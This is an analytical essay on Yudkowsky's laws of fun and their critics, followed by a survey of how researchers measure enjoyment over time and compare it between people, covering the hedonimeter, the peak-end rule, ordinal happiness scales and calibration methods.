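*Harmful Options* (2008) explains why having another option might make real people worse off, even though an ideally rational person who understood the option could ignore it and be no worse off. The psychologist Barry Schwartz argued in *The Paradox of Choice* that having more choices can make people less happy. Yudkowsky connects this with an earlier finding that a loss hurts people about two to two and a half times as much as an equal gain pleases them. A diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may feel giving up the other thirteen as a loss.

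Suppose the best dessert on a menu of two gives a diner 10 units of pleasure, and the best on a menu of fourteen gives 12. If regret over each rejected dessert subtracts 0.4 units, the diner gets 9.6 units from the short menu and 6.8 from the long one. If the diner feels no regret, the long menu is better by 2 units. In 2009, a reader linked to research, summarised by the economist Tyler Cowen, that found no significant effect of this kind, which suggests the regret is often small.

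Yudkowsky's other example adds a single option to a video game, a corridor that leads past all the enemies and gives the player every reward on the way. The player never takes the corridor but can always see it. Yudkowsky expects the game to be less fun, because the player could now have skipped every fight. Several readers had found something similar in real games, including one who was tempted to lower the difficulty after every hard battle in Skyrim.

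Some options are dangerous as well as distracting. If very addictive drugs were always on offer, people would have to go their whole lives without a single lapse of willpower. *31 Laws of Fun* suggests putting dangerous options behind hard-to-open locks, so that anyone able to get past them will understand the risk. The economist Robin Hanson asked in reply whom people should trust to remove their choices. Yudkowsky answered that adults are very rarely justified in taking choices away from other adults who haven't chosen to trust them.

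Under the laws, a designer should change people's surroundings first when the two don't fit together. Editing minds is harder and raises more ethical problems than editing bodies or environments, and a designer who edits minds soon loses the ability to imagine the result. For example, a designer could deal with envy of celebrities by removing the envy or by letting people live in communities where they rarely hear about celebrities. Yudkowsky would try the community first and, if that failed, would prefer a small change to the mind over a large one.

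### One day in the Culture

The laws are easier to judge when applied to a particular day. Tove, an imaginary citizen of the Culture, is two hundred years old and has lived there all her life. Her day is much like one she spent a century ago. She wakes in perfect health and swims across a cold lake before breakfast. She asks a Mind for a boat, which it delivers by noon. In the afternoon she beats a friend at an extremely complicated strategy game, and the result changes nothing else in either of their lives. In the evening she goes to a party, where a gland in her brain supplies a mild euphoria on command. Before bed she does an hour's volunteer work for a poorer civilisation, although a Mind could do it better in a moment.

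Tove's swim passes because it engages her body and senses. Her life is also free of pointless pain, and she has real friends. The boat fails on self-reliance, since Yudkowsky thinks the Mind should have told her to work out how to get one herself. The game is a challenge but has no lasting consequences. Her day resembles one a century earlier, so her life is not improving and she can expect few surprises. The gland is harder to judge. It would be a harmful option if she had to keep resisting it, but she may simply enjoy it at parties.

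Yudkowsky thinks the volunteer work shows the Culture's main fault. The Minds have left Tove a small role to give her life meaning, which makes her less than the main character of her own life. Banks writes that good works were the Culture's only justification for its pleasant life. Yudkowsky replies that a life worth living needs no such justification, and that the Culture would eventually run out of people to rescue.

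The Mind could try to repair some of these faults by giving Tove timber and letting her learn to build the boat, which her friends could then depend on for a long voyage. That would help if she wants to become a good boatbuilder, but not if she wants to be useful. *David Udell's Shortform* explains that robots could leave people some unsolved mathematics or some evil to fight, but helping isn't practical benevolence if the helper had to ask for the danger to be left in place. Tove's friends would be relying on her boat only because the Mind had agreed not to provide a better one.

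### Alicorn's objections

In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012), a writer of utopian fiction, went through Yudkowsky's laws of fun and found many that she would hate to live under. She suspects that people differ more than lists like his allow for.

Alicorn sees nothing wrong with a life that stays excellent. If people adapt and their enjoyment fades, then their lives aren't staying excellent, and if it doesn't fade, she would like to go straight to the best life and stay there. She and Yudkowsky could agree about how far people adapt and still disagree about whether a life must keep improving. If someone could live at 9 and go on feeling 9 forever, Alicorn would call that a success, but it would fall short of the law that each life should get better and better.

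Alicorn, who prefers pleasures she knows about in advance, responded to the law on pleasant surprises with a long scream. She asks whether anyone would stop her from planning a predictable future. Stopping her would be odd in a world where people are supposed to make their own destinies. Ozy records in *Interview with Alicorn on how story conflict is optional* that she also dislikes suspense in fiction.

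On self-reliance, Alicorn points out that the laws leave out what people can do for each other. Hunter-gatherers ate food that others had caught and listened to music that others played. She might want to play the flute today, even if she isn't scheduled to whittle one until the seventeenth century of her life. If an AI could help her but refuses, she will resent it as she resented busywork at school. A reader suggested, probably as a joke, that she could earn a flute by completing a singing quest, and another replied that the best flute players might not be able to sing.

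One reader thought Alicorn was exaggerating the hardship when she pictured eating insects for fifty years while she learned to fire pottery. A fairer comparison might be eating ordinary modern food in a world where far better food exists. But even that is a worse life than she could have had, and she would know it. Alicorn says she doesn't want to stop anyone else from living by their own strength, and objects only to forcing people to live that way.

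She also objects that she would not want to live on the ancestral savanna, which Yudkowsky uses as a model of surroundings that engage the senses. Robert Miles replied that the law is only that something more like a savanna is better than a windowless office. She thinks Yudkowsky's suggestion of nudging men and women towards what the other sex wants contradicts his law against tampering with minds. In three minutes she thought of several changes to their surroundings that might help instead, including perfect birth control and better information about sex.

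Her general objection is that any ban will disappoint someone. Unless the designers deceive people, those who want a forbidden thing will know that somebody decided they shouldn't have it. In the interview with Ozy, she says a utopia should be "roomier", with a place for woodworkers, for people who devote themselves to finishing a video game a tenth of a second faster, and for grouchy hermits.

More room would answer most of these complaints, but not all of them. If Yudkowsky is right about the corridor, a Mind that will do anything for Alicorn makes boatbuilding less meaningful for a neighbour who could ask it for a boat. Alicorn and the neighbour could live in separate places with different rules, but the neighbour might know that the other place exists and would then still see the corridor.

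### Advice for designers or for novelists

Vladimir Nesov replied to Alicorn that Yudkowsky intended the sequence to train people to notice flaws in proposed utopias, which they don't notice unaided, and never as a set of rules for an AI to enforce. Nesov thinks the sequence even supports the view that nobody should write such rules by hand, since any simple list would be open to objections like Alicorn's. He says a designer should instead give the AI a way to work out what the rules should be.

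This answers the charge that Yudkowsky wants to ban flutes. He also admits at the end of *31 Laws of Fun* that the list is incomplete, since it leaves out humour, and that nobody has yet satisfied all the laws at once. But the reply doesn't show that the laws are true. If most people are happy with a steady, predictable life, someone trained on the sequence will find flaws in utopias that have none.

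Readers also disagreed about whether the laws concern real futures. A reader called taw thought that fictional and real utopias had nothing to do with each other. taw argued that a world war makes a good international conflict in a novel, but that a good one in reality is months of trade negotiations over a boring legal document. taw also expected people in a real utopia to spend hundreds of hours watching kitten videos, which no character in a utopian novel does. TheOtherDave took the laws as advice on fiction and noted that a real utopia, unlike an invented one, doesn't have to appeal to outsiders. thomblake thought the laws were about real utopias, with some writing tips added.

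The text supports thomblake, because Yudkowsky points out several ways in which a good story differs from a good future. Stories have to contain some pain, for example, whether or not it should be abolished in reality. A real civilisation could also change people so that they don't mind superior beings, but a novelist can't do that to readers.

The laws on strangeness apply mainly to fiction. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky argues that Benjamin Franklin would find parts of the modern world frightening and disgusting, including some that are improvements. A better future should therefore shock us too. Yudkowsky tried inventing one by adding every arguably good idea that offended him, such as keeping science secret so that people could enjoy discovering it. But he warns against designing the real future this way, because most shocking changes are for the worse. Alicorn agrees, pointing out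 that the plumbing in her house is in the bathrooms, not on the roof. People specifying a good future can use such exercises to question their assumptions without requiring that future to be strange.

### Testable claims and value judgements

Most of the remaining laws combine a testable claim about what people enjoy with an untestable judgement about what makes a life good.

| Requirement | What research could test | What remains a value judgement |
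|---|---|---|
| Challenge | Whether people enjoy an activity less when it becomes easier | Whether a victory has to be real |
| Improvement and surprise | How fully people adapt to a good life, and whether they prefer surprises | Whether a life that stays excellent lacks anything |
| Self-reliance | Whether people get more enjoyment from things they made themselves | Whether growing stronger is good in itself |
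| Lasting consequences | Whether people tire of disconnected episodes | Whether a life should form a story |
| Small communities, no superior minds | Whether people are happier with fewer rivals and more say over rules | Whether being needed matters apart from feeling needed |
| Fewer harmful options | Whether unused shortcuts make an activity less enjoyable | When one person may remove another's options |
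| Surroundings before minds | Which kind of change goes wrong more often | How much of human nature to keep |

The claim about shortcuts would be among the easiest to test. Researchers could give two groups the same game, add the visible corridor for one group, and compare the enjoyment of players in that group who never used it with the enjoyment of players in the other group. The average difference would help someone designing a world for millions of people. But researchers could infer little about Alicorn from it, so they would also want to know how widely the players' answers varied.

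Even a well-tested claim would hold only for minds like ours. In Bostrom's plastic utopia, people could edit out boredom, envy and the wish to be needed, and then steady pleasure among the far more capable Minds might suit them perfectly. Yudkowsky is reluctant to go that far, and worries that abolishing the hedonic treadmill would come dangerously close to tampering with boredom. LessWrong's wiki urges caution because people have only their present values to judge by. It says they should drop the values they reject on reflection, such as bloodlust, and keep the ones they endorse, such as curiosity. Research could show that curious people get bored in the Culture, but not whether to change the Culture or make people less curious.

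## Measuring one person's enjoyment over time

To test whether a visible shortcut spoils a game, we need to measure how much each player enjoys the game. Hedonists and defenders of most objective-list theories need to measure enjoyment over whole lives, and to combine good and bad moments into one quantity.

### Edgeworth's hedonimeter

The economist Francis Edgeworth, in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), imagined an ideal instrument for measuring a person's pleasure over time, the hedonimeter. It would continually trace the level of pleasure as a curve on a moving sheet. The curve might fluctuate with the person's passions, stay near zero for hours or briefly shoot up. The amount of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. If someone spends 60 minutes at level 6, the area is a rectangle of 60 × 6 = 360 units. If the level keeps changing, the area is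 the sum of many thin rectangles, called the integral of the level over time.

Edgeworth's unit of height was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice. He treated all such increases as equal, because if one were more pleasant than another, it would have to contain at least two noticeable steps. He admitted nobody could prove they were equal. He also thought people could compare pleasures only roughly, about as well as an examiner can mark essays.

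Measuring duration by the clock raised another difficulty, because thought and feeling may run faster at some times than at others. Suppose one state is three steps above zero and another is two, and experience runs twice as fast in the first. If we multiply intensity by speed, then over the same clock time the first scores 3 × 2 = 6 and the second 2 × 1 = 2. Edgeworth doubted that this correction mattered much, since people probably take speed into account when they judge how intense a pleasure is.

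### When moments can be added

Twentieth-century economists mostly stopped trying to measure pleasure. They used "utility" for whatever explains people's choices, and assumed that rational people choose what they will enjoy. *Back to Bentham?* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) returns to the older meaning of utility, pleasure and pain, which it calls experienced utility, and gives an example in which choices fail to reveal it. A man with severe amnesia owns two toasters, one of which gives him a painful shock. He forgets the shock by the next morning, so he is equally likely to use either toaster. His choices suggest that the toasters are equally good for him, but a hedonimeter would register the pain of the shock.

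Kahneman and colleagues start from readings of how good each moment feels and ask when it makes sense to add them up. They lay down three conditions:

- Adding a stretch of neutral experience makes the whole neither better nor worse.
- Improving any moment never makes the whole worse.
- Replacing one part with a better part always improves the whole, whatever comes before or after it.

Anyone who accepts all three conditions must rank experiences by a sum over time. They may have to adjust the readings before adding them, because a reading of 6 may not be twice as good as a reading of 3. Adding the raw readings requires a cardinal scale. To guarantee one, Kahneman and colleagues replace the third condition with the condition that two experiences keep their ranking if both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time.

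These conditions imply that the order of moments makes no difference. Order can still affect how a moment feels: a long walk is more pleasant after a morning at a desk than after a morning of tennis. Kahneman and colleagues argue that the readings taken during the walk will reflect this difference. Their reply doesn't answer someone who thinks that the shape of a life also matters apart from its effect on how people feel. They leave that dispute open, because they apply their theory only where someone has already decided that enjoyment is the relevant standard.

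*Back to Kahneman* raises a more practical problem. The readings have to capture everything relevant about how a moment feels, and each episode has to be independent of the others it might be combined with. Perhaps few episodes meet both conditions. For instance, a holiday can change how the next month of work feels. A record of a person's whole life would include such effects, but researchers usually measure an hour or a day.

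### Ways of taking readings

Experience sampling comes closest to the hedonimeter in everyday use. A phone or beeper prompts people several times a day to record how they feel at that moment. *Support for the coverage EMA* explains that frequent prompts reduce memory errors because people report each experience soon after it happens. Researchers can estimate the area from a person's answers. If the answers average 5 points above neutral over a 16-hour day, the estimate is 80 point-hours. The method can easily miss a short burst of joy between two prompts. Stopping to answer could also spoil the experience, but Kahneman and colleagues cite several studies in which reporting feelings in real time had little or no effect on how people later judged an episode.

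In the day reconstruction method, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work. They write down how long each episode lasted and rate how they felt during it. This covers the whole day without interrupting it, and the durations are needed to add up enjoyment across episodes. But the method relies on people's memory.

Life-satisfaction questions are much quicker to answer. In a pilot survey by the Happier Lives Institute, the typical respondent answered one in about six and a half seconds. Diener et al. (2018) treat life satisfaction as an overall judgement, separate from its causes, so good friendships may help to predict high satisfaction but are not part of it. A satisfaction score can't give the area under the curve, because it doesn't show how long the person spent at each level of enjoyment.

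Brain measures might one day replace asking people how they feel, but they can measure wanting instead of liking. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues studied rats that had lost nearly all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The rats no longer sought out food, yet they still licked their lips at a sweet taste as other rats do. Extra dopamine makes animals work harder for sugar without seeming to like it more. Similarly, people with addictions can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Someone who designed a future using dopamine activity as a hedonimeter could therefore produce craving rather than pleasure.

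Researchers therefore have to check any brain measure against other signs of pleasure, such as what people report and subtle facial expressions. Kahneman and colleagues note that such signs agree imperfectly, and suggest using what the signs have in common to measure how a moment feels.

### Why memory disagrees with the total

In an experiment that Kahneman and colleagues describe, 32 people each went through two painful trials. In one, they held a hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the other, they did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water slowly warmed to 15°C. Half did the longer trial first. The experimenters then told them they had to repeat one of the trials and could choose which.

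The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some more, but 69% of the 32 participants chose to repeat it. For 21 of them, the pain fell clearly during the last 30 seconds, from an average of 8.5 to 4.4 on a scale from 0 to 14. Seventeen of these people chose the longer trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. Most participants knew which trial had lasted longer, so they had not lost track of time. When other people saw descriptions of a short and a long trial side by side, nearly all of them chose the short one.

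According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode mainly by the average of how it felt at its most intense moment and at its end. They give its length little or no weight, which psychologists call duration neglect. In one study, patients at a Toronto hospital reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. Their later ratings of the total pain had a correlation of 0.67 with the peak-end average, but only 0.03 with the length of the procedure. A meta-analysis by Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, found that the peak-end effect is large and holds up across the conditions they examined.

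The rule applies to pleasure too. Suppose someone walks for an hour with their enjoyment steady at level 6, where 0 is neutral, and could keep walking for another half-hour at level 3.

| | 60 minutes at 6 | The same, plus 30 minutes at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 360 | 450 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |
| Peak-end score | 6 | 4.5 |

The longer walk has the higher total, while the shorter one has the higher average and peak-end score. But the shorter walk's average leaves out the half-hour after it ends. If the walker would spend that time waiting for a bus at level 0, the average over the full 90 minutes is 4 for the short walk and 5 for the long one. Over any fixed period, the total and the average rank the options the same way.

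Total and average enjoyment can rank lives differently when the lives differ in length. Judged by the average, a life gets worse if it gains years that are pleasant but less pleasant than the rest. People often judge lives this way, rating a wonderful life that ends abruptly above the same life with some mildly pleasant years added. If people could live for thousands of years, a designer who followed these judgements might end people's lives while they were still enjoying them.

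The peak-end rule works less well for ordinary days. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* reports a study that used day reconstruction in three national samples. The average feeling over the day, weighted by the length of each episode, best predicted how people rated the day, and how the day ended hardly mattered. In other research, the influence of the peak and the end weakened after somewhere between three and seven weeks. Even so, people don't seem to add up their feelings as a hedonist would. Mason, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs between remembering and online evaluation in retrospective evaluation*, note that people's judgements imply an average, although the sum of its parts would usually be the best summary of an experience.

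Remembering is an experience, so a hedonist has some reason to care about memories. In another colonoscopy study, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of the 682 patients. The extra minute was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the other half did. The extra minute lowered their total enjoyment at the time. But a better memory might make a patient more willing to have another colonoscopy, which could save their life. A complete total would include the enjoyment in any years of life gained, as well as the extra minute of discomfort.

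### Whether the steps on a survey scale are equal

In all of these sums, a point counts the same everywhere on the scale. Suppose someone rates the two hours of one afternoon 5 and 5, and the two hours of another 2 and 7. The first has the higher average, 5 against 4.5. But if the step from 5 to 7 is really worth five units, the 7 should count as 10, and the second afternoon has the higher average, 6 against 5. If the second afternoon's hours had been rated 6 and 7, its average would be higher under any rescaling that kept the ratings in order, because both of its hours would be better than either hour of the first.

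Happiness surveys often offer only ordered answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", which leaves the distances between them unknown. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, argue that this problem affects almost all comparisons of average happiness. Researchers can say which of two groups is happier on average only under strong conditions, which Bond and Lang think real data are unlikely ever to meet. *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* re-examines nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. None of them holds without further assumptions about how happiness is distributed.

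Bond and Lang showed that stretching the scale can reverse a result, but not how much stretching it takes or how people use the scale. Kaiser and Lepinteur investigated both questions in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2026). They asked 1,127 people in Britain and the United States to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10. Each person then moved sliders, one for each answer, along a line until the gaps matched what they had meant by the numbers. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting equal spacing.

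Kaiser and Lepinteur score how uneven the gaps are from 0, when all are equal, to 1, when a single gap takes up the whole scale. The score is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by its largest possible value. About 36% of people said they had meant the gaps to be equal. The average score was 0.17 among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, and very few scored above 0.5. Most estimates from other methods were between 0.12 and 0.17. One of these methods compares people's ratings of their own height with their actual height.

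This is large enough to matter for one person's total, though Kaiser and Lepinteur call it mild. Someone for whom five of the ten gaps are worth 1.5 points and the other five are worth 0.5 also scores 0.17, even though some of their steps are three times as large as others. If different people stretch different parts of the scale, some of the errors will cancel out in a survey of thousands, but not in one person's record.

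Kaiser and Lepinteur then re-analysed more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 economics papers. Most of the papers were about wellbeing, and the rest used similar scales for topics such as trust and attitudes to risk. For each estimate, they looked for the least uneven scale that would reverse its direction, for example by making something that seemed to raise wellbeing seem to lower it. Scales about as uneven as people's real ones could reverse 25% of the wellbeing estimates. If any ordered scale was allowed, the figure rose to about 60%. An earlier version of the paper (Kaiser and Lepinteur, 2025) set a stricter limit on which scales counted as plausible and reported 18% instead of 25%.

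These figures exaggerate the danger because the search uses the most damaging scale for each estimate separately. Most of the estimates are also for background factors that the original papers didn't report. Among the results that the papers discussed and found statistically significant, almost none could change direction if people used the scale in plausible ways. Bond and Lang are right that the direction of a result depends on assumptions about the scale, but those assumptions are usually safe for well-supported results.

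Estimates of the size of a change in satisfaction are much less reliable than estimates of its direction. In American data with a median income of $54,000, Kaiser and Lepinteur estimate that it would take about $226,000 a year to make up for the lower satisfaction associated with unemployment. If the steps on the satisfaction scale are slightly uneven, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. Adding up enjoyment requires knowing both direction and size, but a survey can often show only that a change makes people better off, not whether the gain outweighs a loss of something else.

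### The neutral point

Calculating a total also requires a neutral point, which counts as zero. The longer walk scored higher because level 3 was above neutral. If neutral were at 4 on the same scale, the first hour would contribute 60 × 2 = 120 and the extra half-hour would contribute 30 × −1 = −30, lowering the total from 120 to 90. If neutral were exactly 3, the extra half-hour would make no difference. The choice of neutral point can change which of two experiences has the higher total only if they differ in length.

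The Happier Lives Institute gives an example with larger stakes. One programme raises 100 people's wellbeing from 6 to 8 for a year, a gain of 200 points. Another lets 100 people live a year longer at 6. The second programme is three times as good as the first if the neutral point is 0, because it gains 600 points, but only half as good if the neutral point is 5, because it gains 100. The same problem arises when adding whole lives. A new person who would always live at level 4 raises the total if the neutral point is 1 and lowers it if the neutral point is 5.

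In a pilot survey of 128 people in Britain, the institute tried to find the neutral point for life satisfaction. On average, people put being neither satisfied nor dissatisfied at 5.3 out of 10. But the 79 people asked at what level their own life would stop being worth living put it at 1.3 on average, and almost half chose 0. They may have cared about more than satisfaction, or imagined a bad period instead of a whole life. Some may have felt it was wrong to call any life not worth living. These possibilities make 1.3 a weak basis for deciding whether to lengthen or create lives.

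The neutral point may be easier to find for single moments. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and pain to hot and cold. A person who keeps one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer one will eventually feel neither hot nor cold in either, so the neutral feeling is the same even though the temperatures differ. A hedonist can also use the corresponding feeling, neither pleasant nor unpleasant, as the zero for a whole life. On that view, living longer is good for someone whenever the extra time will contain more pleasure than pain, even if they are dissatisfied with it.

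The hedonist still needs to know how much pleasure makes up for a given pain. If someone has 10 minutes of pleasure followed by 50 minutes of mild pain, the hour is good overall only if the pleasure is more than five times as intense as the pain. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that some people feel no regret about their addictions because, when they look back, they give too little weight to how long the mild pain lasts.

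### Adaptation to good circumstances

Suppose a woman moves into a post-scarcity society and rates her life 9 in the first month but 7, her old score, a year later. She may have adapted, so that she enjoys her new life no more than her old one. Or she may still enjoy it more but use the scale differently, because she now compares her life with better ones. The hedonimeter's reading would also fall back in the first case but stay high in the second. The Happier Lives Institute mentions this kind of change in scale use as a possible reason why countries that grow richer don't seem to become happier.

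Asking people how they feel in the moment only reduces this problem, because they still have to turn the feeling into a number. Researchers could ask the woman to rate both her first month and the present on today's scale. If she gives both a 7, her scale has probably shifted, and if she gives the first month a 9, her enjoyment has probably faded. But this test would rely on her memory, and the cold-water experiment shows how memory can be unreliable.

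Diener, Lucas and Scollon argue that the hedonic treadmill, the theory that people always adapt back to neutral, needs revising. People's set points, the levels they return to, aren't neutral, and they differ from person to person, partly because of temperament. One person can also have several set points, since pleasant feelings, unpleasant feelings and life satisfaction can move in different directions. A single survey question may therefore miss a change that another would pick up.

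If someone's set point is above neutral, a longer life adds to their total enjoyment even if they adapt to everything in it. Raising the set point could also add more than improving their circumstances. Suppose a gift raises a person's enjoyment by 3 points and the effect fades steadily to nothing over 30 days. The gain is 45 point-days. Raising the person's set point by one point would add 365 point-days in a year.

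### Readings from altered minds

Most of these measures would fail for people who could edit their own brains. People disagree about what a 10 means on a scale from 0 to 10. In the institute's pilot survey, 34% took it to mean the most satisfied any human could be, while 42% took it to mean the most satisfied they themselves could become. If brain editing doubled the most pleasure a person could feel, both groups would have to redefine 10, and someone whose enjoyment had doubled might then give the same answer as before.

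Other changes would raise the readings without making anyone's experience better. Designers could make people answer "10" whatever they feel, or erase the memory of every painful hour, as amnesia did for the man with the toasters. They could increase the dopamine signals that drive wanting. Even a count in Edgeworth's units could be inflated. If an edit let someone notice steps in pleasure half as large, the same evening would contain twice as many units, although it might feel no better.

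How fast a mind runs would matter far more than Edgeworth expected. He thought people could allow for speed in their own judgements, which is plausible when a dream or an absorbing book makes an hour feel somewhat longer. But a mind that ran a thousand times as fast as a human brain would have about six weeks of experience in an hour, and a designer who measured by the clock would count almost none of it.

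Kahneman and colleagues assume that a reading means the same thing throughout a person's life, and accept that this probably fails when someone compares their feelings as a baby with their feelings as an adult. A redesigned mind could differ from the original by much more than that. Making the changes in small steps might keep the scale consistent. After each step, the person could repeat some familiar experiences, such as a favourite meal or a cold swim, and say how they compare with before. Small errors could still build up over hundreds of steps, and nobody could compare the last mind directly with the first.

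## Putting different people's enjoyment on one scale

Even perfect records of two people's enjoyment wouldn't show which of them enjoys life more, or which gains more from a change. Suppose Ana and Ben have to choose one of three designs for the society they will both live in. Both have tried all three designs and rated their enjoyment of life in each from 0 to 10.

| Design | Ana | Ben | Total |
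|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Y | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Z | 3 | 5.5 | 8.5 |

X has the highest total when Ana's points and Ben's are treated as worth the same. Moving from Y to X, Ana gains 2 points and Ben loses 1, so Y is better than X if one of Ben's points is worth more than two of Ana's. If one of Ben's points is worth three of Ana's, the totals in Ana's points are 23 for X, 24 for Y and 19.5 for Z.

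The order of the totals depends on the size of each person's points, but not on where each person's scale starts. If all of Ben's ratings are 2 points too low, correcting them adds 2 to every total and leaves the order unchanged. The starting point does matter to someone who ranks by the worst-off person's score. On the raw ratings, the lower of the two scores is 5 in X, 6 in Y and 3 in Z, so Y ranks first. After the correction, the lower scores are 7, 6 and 3, so X ranks first.

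In *A Happy Possibility About Happiness (And Other Subjective) Scales*, the philosopher Michael Plant (2020) names these two degrees of comparability. Minimal cardinality means that a one-point change is the same size for everyone. Maximal cardinality means that each number also stands for the same level for everyone, so Ana's 7 equals Ben's 7.

### Robbins's argument

Many economists once held that an extra pound gives more satisfaction to a poor person than to a rich one, so moving money from rich to poor raises total satisfaction. Robbins (1932), in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, objected that economics cannot show this, because no observation can settle a disagreement between two people about which of them gets more satisfaction from their income. Their own reports conflict, a blood test would not measure satisfaction, and each can examine only their own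 mind by introspection. Ana's choices can show whether she prefers X to Y, but not how her satisfaction compares with Ben's.

Lionel Robbins returned to the subject in 1938 in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reply to the economist Roy Harrod that was reprinted in 1997. The paper retells a story about an official in India who explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin answered that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as the untouchable over there. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but could not think of a scientific way to prove him wrong.

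Robbins thought governments could still compare people by assuming, as an ethical premise, that everyone has an equal capacity for satisfaction in similar circumstances. He therefore thought his dispute with Harrod had only small practical consequences. In *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, the economist Murray Rothbard objected that if there is no unit in which to compare two people's satisfaction, it makes no sense to assume that their capacities are equal. That seems too strong, because two people's pleasures could be equally intense even if nobody had an instrument to confirm it, and an assumption about them could then be true or false. But Rothbard is right that the premise is partly a claim about facts, so adopting it for ethical reasons doesn't make it true.

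Part of the difficulty comes from economists' move away from using "utility" to mean pleasure. *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, points out that comparisons between people look impossible once utility is only a ranking of preferences. The essay likens this change to behaviourism, the movement in psychology that banned talk of thoughts and feelings to be more scientific. If "utility" means enjoyment, it refers to a feeling that has an intensity, and redefining the word doesn't settle how to compare that intensity between people.

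Robbins also asks for a kind of proof that we don't require elsewhere. Nobody can observe another person's pain, yet we are confident that someone with a broken leg is in more pain than someone with a paper cut. People have similar nervous systems, share an evolutionary history and react to injuries in similar ways, and the best explanation is that their pains are similar too. This argument works well for large differences between similar people, but we can't use it to determine whether one of Ben's points is worth one of Ana's or three, and it would be weaker still if one of them had a redesigned brain.

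Plant adds that the public doesn't seem to share the economists' doubts. About as many people answer questions about their happiness as about their education or marital status. If they thought the numbers meant nothing beyond a ranking, choosing between a 6 and a 7 would seem arbitrary, and many would presumably skip the question. The similar response rates are evidence that people think their number communicates something, though they could be wrong about how others will read it.

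### Calibrating survey answers

Part of the problem is that people use numbers differently. Researchers can study this by asking everyone to rate the same thing, as Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023) did with American workers on the online platform MTurk in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*. After removing careless respondents, they had 3,358 people, who rated 33 aspects of their lives on a slider from 0 to 100.

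The same people answered 18 calibration questions, which everyone should answer identically if they all use the scale the same way. Half were visual questions that asked how dark a circle was, how curvy a line was, or how large a region was on the map of an invented continent. The rest were vignettes, short descriptions of a situation that respondents imagined themselves in, such as having a good or a bad memory.

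When Benjamin and colleagues plotted one group's average answers to these questions against another's, the points fell close to a straight line. They therefore describe each person's use of the scale with two numbers. The shifter, *α*, says how far the person's answers lie above or below other people's. The stretcher, *β*, says how widely the person spreads them. If *r* is the answer a person gives and *w* is the answer the average respondent would give in the same state, then, apart from random error,

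*r* − 60 = *α* + *β*(*w* − 60).

The 60 is the point on the scale around which people's use of it varies, as estimated from the data. To put an answer on the common scale, we rearrange the formula:

*w* = 60 + (*r* − 60 − *α*) / *β*.

Suppose Ana has a shifter of 8 and a stretcher of 1.5, and rates her happiness 83. On the common scale she is at 60 + (83 − 60 − 8) / 1.5 = 70. Ben has a shifter of −8 and a stretcher of 0.5, and rates his happiness 57. He is at 60 + (57 − 60 + 8) / 0.5, which is also 70. They are equally happy, although their answers are 26 points apart.

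With these stretchers, one of Ben's points is worth three of Ana's, so Y is better than X. Such a large difference is unusual. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that 95% of people have stretchers between 0.4 and 1.6. If we draw two people at random from their estimated distribution, the chance that the first has more than twice the second's stretcher is about 6%. Shifters vary too, with a standard deviation of about 8 points.

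#### Which groups differed, and what the adjustment changed

People who attended religious services more than once a week rated the same pictures and stories about 5.5 points higher than otherwise similar people who never went. Married people and college graduates also gave higher ratings, while older people and people with higher incomes gave lower ones. Unemployed people spread their ratings more widely. But most differences are between individuals within these groups. Together, the background characteristics explain only 7% of the variation in how high people's ratings are overall (shifters) and 14% of the variation in how widely they spread them (stretchers).

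Adjusting for these differences raised average life satisfaction from 65.9 to 66.9 and left its estimated links with income, marriage and unemployment about the same. The results for freedom from anxiety changed more. Married people's advantage fell from 4.7 points to 3.1, and the advantage associated with each step up in religious attendance fell from 1.8 points to 0.9.

Benjamin and colleagues attribute the different results for the two questions to their average ratings. Most groups use the scale in much the same way when rating something that averages about 70, as life satisfaction nearly does. Their answers diverge nearer the middle, where the average for freedom from anxiety lies.

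Inequality in wellbeing shrank most. The variance of life satisfaction, which measures how far people's answers differ, fell from 662 to 274. About four-fifths of this drop comes from removing random error in people's answers, and only a fifth from correcting for differences in how people use the scale.

One check tested the method on height, which researchers can measure directly. People rated how tall they were from 0 to 100 and separately gave their height in feet and inches. If the ratings had tracked height perfectly, a rise of one standard deviation in height would have gone with a rise of one standard deviation in the rating. The actual rise in the rating was 0.49 standard deviations before the adjustment and 0.85 after it. For weight, the figure went from 0.40 to 0.91. The method removes some of the distortion in how people rate their bodies, which makes it more likely that it does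 the same for feelings.

#### How far the method can go

The method works better for groups than for individuals. Even with 18 questions, the typical error in one person's estimated stretcher was 0.27, almost as large as the real spread between people (0.29). Converting an answer means dividing by the stretcher, so a small error can make the result very wrong. Benjamin and colleagues therefore adjust averages and other statistics for whole groups rather than individual scores. That would help someone compare designs for millions of people, but it wouldn't settle the choice between X and Y for Ana and Ben. More questions would reduce the error. In a follow-up survey, 701 people answered 388 calibration questions, and the estimates for individuals were much less noisy.

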